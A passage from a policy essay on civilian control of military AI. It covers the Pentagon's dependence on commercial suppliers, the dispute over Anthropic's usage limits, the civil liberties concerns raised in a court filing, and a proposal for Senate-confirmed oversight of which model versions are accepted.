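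Toh and Mullins argue that both sides are fighting over power the government should not have given away. In the Second World War, they write, government planners dictated the terms on which industry made weapons. From the end of the 1970s, the government increasingly outsourced development and shed its own capacity to produce weapons and maintain systems. Because the military now mostly rents its AI, it has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. They want the government to rebuild that capacity, starting with data, and to accept the initial cost.

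Their remedy would give officials control over decisions that a better contract leaves with the developer, since officials can direct and dismiss government engineers. But the remedy doesn't include ending purchases of commercial technology, so companies would probably still train the leading models.

Others see the suppliers' limits as a useful restraint on the executive. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a filing by two civil liberties groups in support of Anthropic, calls the Pentagon's promise of "lawful" use "cold comfort". The groups say privacy law is decades behind the technology. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, acknowledged in a memo that it had bought location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search that data. With AI, an agency could quickly link such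 records to names, web browsing and social media posts.

Seventeen former security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, warned in October that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also fear that future administrations will use the ruling to punish companies that fall out of favor.

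These critics identify a gap in the law, but companies are poorly suited to filling it. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov, and OpenAI and Google accepted "all lawful" wording for classified work. When suppliers disagree about a limit, officials can choose one that doesn't impose it. If all suppliers imposed the same limit, it would be effective, but it would also be the private veto that Thayer objects to.

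### Control by the president and control by Congress

The positions also conflict because "civilian control" can mean control by the executive or by Congress. The two branches share control over officer appointments. Congress creates the offices and sets their qualifications, the president nominates, and the Senate must consent for many ranks. The president's appointees make almost all of the government's decisions about models, while Congress provides money, bans some suppliers and receives reports. If officials succeed in removing every supplier's limits, the power suppliers held through those limits will go to the executive rather than to Congress.

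Whether a refusal by a supplier weakens elected civilians therefore depends on what Congress has done:

- If Congress has forbidden a use, a model that refuses it helps to enforce the law against officials who would break it.
- If Congress has expressly authorized the use, a refusal frustrates both branches.
- If Congress has said nothing, a refusal limits the executive while leaving Congress free to decide either way.

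Much of the dispute with Anthropic falls under the last heading. According to the ACLU and CDT, no statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. The main rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. When officials insist on "all lawful uses" in these areas, they are asking for freedom that Congress has not taken away but has not chosen to grant either.

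Courts are unlikely to make the missing decision, because the D.C. Circuit has been reluctant to interfere in the Pentagon's wartime choice of AI suppliers. That leaves Congress as the main outside check.

A Senate vote on every version would be unworkable. If three developers each released six top models a year, the Senate would have to hold 18 votes a year, and one senator with an unrelated grievance could keep the military on an old version for months. Congress could instead give a named official the legal authority to accept or reject versions, and make that position subject to Senate confirmation. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can require confirmation for more types of officers.

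Senators could then ask a nominee which tests a new version must pass and whom the Pentagon tells when a version changes. Their influence over most promotions is similarly indirect, since they confirm the service secretary who appoints the promotion board.
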